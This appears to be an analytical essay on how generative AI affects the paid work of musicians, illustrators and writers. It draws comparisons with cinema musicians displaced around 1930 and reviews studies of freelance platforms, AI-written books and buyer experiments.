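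Several findings are hard to explain without AI. Demirci and colleagues counted how often people searched Google for phrases such as "ChatGPT writing", and found that job posts fell most in the categories where searches rose most. On Pixiv, illustrators of the franchises with the most AI pictures reduced their output most, and interest rates can't explain why the drop was largest there. The stock-image site allowed AI images for some subjects while excluding them from others, and a recession should have affected both groups. The loss of writing work on freelance sites is large, has lasted at least three years and has appeared in every study that looked for it, and AI is very likely the main cause. Other causes could account for most of the small decline in graphic design.

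Freelancers may also have found work elsewhere. A client who trusts a designer can hire her directly and save the platform's fee, and other clients may have moved to rival sites. Chin and colleagues report that posts on Upwork fell overall between 2023 and 2025, but some of those jobs probably still exist elsewhere. No study has yet followed a group of displaced writers or illustrators to see what they did next, as federal investigators did with Washington's cinema musicians in 1931. Researchers can't tell from the number of jobs missing from a platform whether the people who used to do them now earn less.

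### The royalty societies' forecast

In December 2024, CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, published the most widely quoted forecast of lost income. It predicted that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of film and television creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Its members depend on royalties and were campaigning for stricter rules on AI, so they had reason to publicise a large number.

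One of the forecast's assumptions, that AI music would bring in about 20% of streaming services' revenue by 2028, already looks too high. AI music made up 1–3% of streams on Deezer in October 2026, and that share would have to grow roughly tenfold in two years to reach 20%.

The forecast may be more accurate for music for shops, advertisements and television, where cost matters more. It will still be hard to check, because CISAC predicted how much less creators would earn than they would have without AI. The forecast could therefore be right even if royalties are higher in 2028 than in 2024.

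## Where does the comparison with generative tools hold, and where does it fail?

People draw different lessons about AI from the cinema musicians of 1930. Some expect paid creative work to collapse again, while others expect it to move to live and personal forms, where buyers want a human being. Still others point out that musicians have feared new machines for over a century and music has survived.

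### Three readings of the same history

Dror Poleg's *Stop The Music* makes the best short case for expecting a collapse. In about 1930, a Chicago critic thought musicians were safe because films had a long way to go before they could duplicate living players. Poleg replies that films never duplicated them but didn't need to, because they gave cinemas another way to supply music. So even if AI songs are mediocre, that doesn't show that musicians' jobs are safe. Gust Moons, who works in artist management, argues in Hypebot's *Mark My Words* (2026) that a song generator does the artist's whole job, whereas a synthesizer still needs a musician.

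In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek starts with the player piano, which by 1895 could play music without a skilled pianist. He notes that hotels and bars still hire pianists, and that the United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. He concedes that cinema musicians lost work. A reader replied that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. By these figures, there are a little over half as many musicians per person as in 1900, and the count doesn't measure their earnings.

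In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas makes a more general argument that human work should survive. When machines make some goods cheap, people spend the money they save on whatever they want more of as they get richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because people could eat only so much and bought other things. Imas expects the next shift to favour a "relational sector", in which the human being is part of what the customer pays for.

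Live entertainment before the Second World War fits this theory poorly. By Bakker's figures, it was a luxury that richer families bought far more of, yet it shrank as incomes rose because film was so much cheaper. Demand that rises with income doesn't protect a trade from a close enough substitute. Imas's sector also includes nurses, teachers and therapists, so his forecast could come true even as illustrators leave their trade to retrain as therapists.

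People who think the fear of generative AI is misplaced can cite plenty of earlier false alarms. In 1982, members of the British Musicians' Union called for a ban on synthesizers and drum machines, according to TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026). Mulligan (2026), in *What history really tells us about AI's potential*, says designers once thought software would destroy creativity, and that hardly anything is now designed without it. The economist Paul Ormerod, in *The economics of superstars*, argues that most people in the arts earned little long before AI, which he calls "just one more challenge".

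These examples show that an art can absorb a new machine, but not that the people who made a living from the old methods kept their jobs. In *Why We Cannot Recreate the Broadway Golden Age*, the historian Steven Mintz (2026) similarly argues that photography pushed painters towards impressionism and abstraction. That was good for painting, but it gave no income to a miniaturist who lost her sitters in 1860. Mulligan himself acknowledges that AI, unlike design software, is a business model as well as a tool, because its makers may end up selling entertainment directly to the public.

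### Copying a performance and making a new one

Recording made copies of a performance, so every new song still needed at least one session with musicians. Generative tools can produce a song without a session, so they also threaten the studio work that recording created.

Generative tools can also do work that recordings couldn't. A record could replace the band in a bar, but it couldn't supply a new tune for a particular advertisement, so someone still had to write and play one. Christopher White, a music theorist quoted in Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, thinks most jobs making jingles and podcast themes will probably disappear. Duke University's *When the Studio Lets the Algorithm In* draws a similar contrast with the camera, which reproduces what is in front of it, while AI can imitate human expression in almost any medium.

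In one respect, though, a generated song is a weaker substitute than a record, because it has no performer. Records and films gave audiences a human performer, usually a more famous one than the local theatre could afford. Buyers who care about hearing a person therefore have a reason to refuse generated songs that cinema audiences in 1930 did not have for refusing recorded music.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used simple computer games to test whether buyers do care. Participants redesigned a basic game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, and could play the game between rounds. For comparison, a language model sent the same agent a single message and never tested the result. Other participants then said how much real money they would pay to play each new game instead of the basic one.

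Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the games AI had designed alone and 37 cents for those by ordinary participants. Games by professionals in creative industries drew higher offers than those by amateurs, but lower offers than the AI games. Buyers offered about 7 cents more for the AI games when they weren't told who had designed each game and 6 cents more when they were, which is no clear difference. The human designers had expected their games to draw higher offers than the AI games, and the professionals expected a lead of 17 cents.

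The experiment's results apply best to cheap, anonymous products. Buyers played for about a minute and had never heard of the designers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would choose an AI game over one by a designer they had followed for years. Only 51 of the 180 professionals worked in video games, and all the human designers had to work through written instructions. But much paid creative work is also anonymous, and the result is bad news for the people who do it.

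Imas reports a contrary result for art prints. In his experiment with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy rather than one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. This larger premium could help a painter who sells originals. But a magazine illustration or a pop song exists in thousands of copies, so its maker can't charge for exclusivity.

### Stars and everyone else

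Koenig found that television made a few local performers rich by giving them a larger audience, which a music generator doesn't do. If listeners used one to make their own songs, they would have fewer favourites in common, and stars could be worse off. But people faced with endless choice may stick to performers they already know.

Streaming showed signs of this before song generators were any good. *AI did it my way* (2025), a reposted *Economist* article, reports that amateurs added tens of millions of tracks to Spotify between 2017 and 2022. The number of artists earning at least $1,000 a year in royalties rose by 155%, and the number earning at least $10 million rose by 425%. Artists in between did least well. Spotify's growth in those years would have pushed more artists over any fixed threshold, but it would not by itself explain why the middle lagged.

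Books now provide evidence about AI itself. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published novels sold on Amazon, all released since January 2023. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the sample, but only 12% of early sales and 10% of the 5% of books with the highest early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

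Books without AI text still lead at the top of the market, but that lead isn't secure. By 2026, nearly a third of the books newly entering the sample's top 25 in each genre contained substantial AI text. None of the books had a disclosure about AI text, and eight AI-heavy titles under one pen name grossed $1.7 million. Readers can evidently become loyal to an author's name without knowing how the books were written.

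In the study's sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold. That gap is hard to interpret because the sample contains no books from before 2023, so it was bound to fill up with older titles, which usually sell less than new ones. A better test compares each book's revenue up to 90 days after release. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, this revenue fell for books with no AI text in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, which AI had reached latest and least. The genres may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the view that AI books take money from human ones.

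### Dependence on earlier human work

Record companies needed musicians for every new release, which gave Petrillo's recording bans their force. AI companies also depend on human work, because their models learn from it. *Market Design for AI* (2026) warns that taking this work without payment gives people less reason to make more. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) models platforms that can buy from people or use AI, and finds that their demand for human work falls but that they still need some of it.

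Being indispensable as a group doesn't give each member much bargaining power. Suno has told a court that it trained on "tens of millions of recordings". If the total was 20 million, a musician who made 100 of them contributed 0.0005%, and the company wouldn't notice if she stopped recording. Stronger copyright may not fix this. *Market Design for AI* finds that even strong individual rights leave creators with too little incentive, and Luo and colleagues show that payments for training can speed up displacement.

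We don't know how much new human work generators will need. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare phrases that occur in no more than five older books and are absent from a huge sample of the internet. Bestselling books with substantial AI text contained more of these phrases than other bestsellers did, and among those AI books, the highest earners contained the most. This suggests that AI books benefit from distinctive human writing, though shared phrases alone don't prove copying. But that writing can be old, so a generator trained on a century of romance novels may satisfy romance readers long after new human novels stop appearing. Mulligan also expects models to learn increasingly from AI output.

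If the supply of new human work shrinks, readers and listeners may eventually tire of what generative tools produce, and companies would then have to pay people for something new. This would help artists, but perhaps not those who lost their income in the meantime.

### Speed and improvement

The share of American workers who said they used AI at work doubled to 40% between 2023 and 2025, according to figures cited by Conlon and Schwardmann, who say AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. These figures measure how many workers use AI, not how many have lost work to it. Entertainment has also adopted technology quickly before, as most American cinemas installed sound in under four years. But the equipment cost each cinema thousands of dollars, while Suno's two million subscribers pay an average of about $150 a year, if subscriptions bring in nearly all its revenue.

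The speed at which a trade shrinks affects how many workers lose their jobs, because people retire gradually. If 3% of a trade's workers retire each year and nobody replaces them, the trade can halve in 23 years without dismissals. If it halves in three years, only nine of every 100 workers will have retired, and another 41 will have to be dismissed. Work declined slowly for British dance bands and quickly for cinema musicians.

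Past substitutes often improved in large steps years apart, such as vinyl discs or better loudspeakers. Generative tools have kept improving within a single year, as the rise in AI agents' success on freelance projects shows. In the first section's model, losses speed up as the substitute gets closer to the original. Evidence from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to 2027, and findings of little harm will go out of date sooner than findings of serious harm.

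### Artists who use the tools themselves

The best reason to think of generators as instruments is that illustrators and composers can use them, whereas a cinema pianist had no use for a film's soundtrack. The Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi has used Suno to make snippets in the style of different eras, instead of sampling existing songs. The jazz pianist Herbie Hancock has been trying it too, although he thinks much of its output sounds like "elevator music", according to the newsletter ted241.

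The same newsletter describes a machine that RCA's engineers built in the 1950s to automate the writing of popular songs. RCA intended an earlier version to cut what record companies paid union musicians. The composer Milton Babbitt used the later version to write music that no formula would have produced, which shows that artists can use a tool in ways its makers didn't intend.

A tool that saves one musician money can still take paid work from another. Suno advertises its studio software as removing "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts". A songwriter who buys it may release more songs and earn more, but the bass player she used to hire gets nothing. If all songwriters buy it, they also have to compete with one another's extra songs. Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample included 385 novelists who kept releasing AI-heavy books. Of these, 287 published more each month than before,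 in a market where revenue per book was falling.

Displaced artists could also move into a new trade, as a small fraction of cinema musicians did in radio. Player pianos created work for musicians who recorded the rolls and people who punched them. Generative tools have created some jobs correcting their mistakes, but each new model makes fewer mistakes to correct. Live performance is a more durable source of work for musicians, but it is already crowded and offers little to most illustrators and copywriters.

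### How beginners learn

The sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year interviewing creative workers. In *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, they argue that routine commissions pay for the practice that can turn a mediocre writer in her twenties into a great one by her forties. Losing those commissions would matter even if AI never equals the best artists. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told them she could not have lived as an artist without early jobs colouring comics and making art for video games. Paisley (2026), in *AI and the Future of Artistic Labor*, fears the same loss in theatre, where a producer who generates a competent sound design also removes the job on which a future designer would have learned.

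Employers have little reason to prevent this. Suppose an assistant costs a comics studio $30,000 a year and does colouring worth $35,000. If software can do the colouring for $1,000, the studio will drop her, even though she would have learned as much on the job as before. The industry loses a future artist, but no single studio bears that loss. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, a novice who works beside an expert acquires the expert's skill, including the parts nobody can write down. The concern is that automation lets experts manage without novices.

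Vaudeville is the best-known earlier example. According to PBS, the comedian George Burns was so bad at first that bookers would not hire him twice, so he worked under more than two dozen names. By 1961 his friend Jack Benny was complaining that a new comedian's first television spot went out to the whole country and every critic. He quoted Burns as saying, "There's no place for an actor to be lousy any more." Tralfaz's *New Comedians and Jack Benny* (2021), which reprints the interview, says new comedians found a way to improve anyway. Neither gives figures, and Benny admitted that new comedians could still work in nightclubs.

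Orchestras provide a better test. Cinemas had been a route into paid playing. *Music for a Living*, a 1927 Auckland newspaper article, reports that picture-house orchestras were drawing so many players from amateur ranks that their teachers were worried. Those jobs had gone by the early 1930s. *International Musician* (1959), the American union's journal, described a "growing shortage" of string players, and ICSOM's *1964 minutes*, from a conference of orchestra players, mention two symposiums on the same problem. Someone who was 20 when the cinemas dismissed their musicians would have been nearly 50 by 1959, so the missing players were from about the generation that lost those jobs. But the Depression and the war also interrupted careers, and none of these sources attributes the shortage to the cinemas.

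The shortage didn't last. *Concepts in String Playing* says that by 1978 there were more good string players than orchestras could use. Cinema orchestras had not come back, so players must have learned elsewhere. People who wanted orchestras to survive helped. In 1959, for example, a women's association in St. Louis offered a young player a season in the city's symphony as a paid apprentice. If this is a guide, losing beginners' work causes a gap of perhaps a generation, which schools and donors can eventually fill.

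People can also learn from cheap substitutes. Fats Waller and Duke Ellington practised with piano rolls, and a student can now have software accompany her at any hour. But practising this way doesn't pay her rent, so the lasting harm may be to people like Ortiz, who need an income while they are learning.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI is more dangerous in this respect than cash machines or office software, because it often does the tasks on which beginners learn. This seems true of comic colouring, but the paper's evidence is mainly about junior programmers. Teutloff and colleagues found that freelance clients wanted fewer novices, which gives the argument some support in creative work but doesn't show that fewer people are learning.

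### What would tell the forecasts apart

All three forecasts are consistent with some job losses in the next few years, so further reports of losses won't help show which is right. They differ more on the following measures.

| Measure | If paid work collapses | If it moves to live and personal forms | If the tools become ordinary instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-paid creative jobs, per head of population | Fall in nearly every trade | Fall in recorded and printed work, rise in live work and personal commissions | Recover after a dip |
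| Entry-level hiring | Stays low | Recovers only where customers meet the artist | Recovers, mostly for people who use AI |
| Labelled human work | Sales shrink and most sellers can't charge extra | Both its price and its sales rise | Buyers stop asking how artists made it |
| Hourly earnings of artists who use AI | Fall as others adopt it | Fall behind those of live performers | Stay higher for years |

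Total employment would be a less useful measure, because it stays the same if a thousand part-time singers replace a thousand full-time illustrators. The middle of the pay range matters most, because that is where television caused damage and where Spotify's artists fell behind.

Prices are the easiest of these measures to misread, because a trade can shrink while its surviving members charge high prices, as happened with painted miniatures. A doubling in the price of human-made illustration by 2030 would support Imas's argument only if illustrators were also selling more work.
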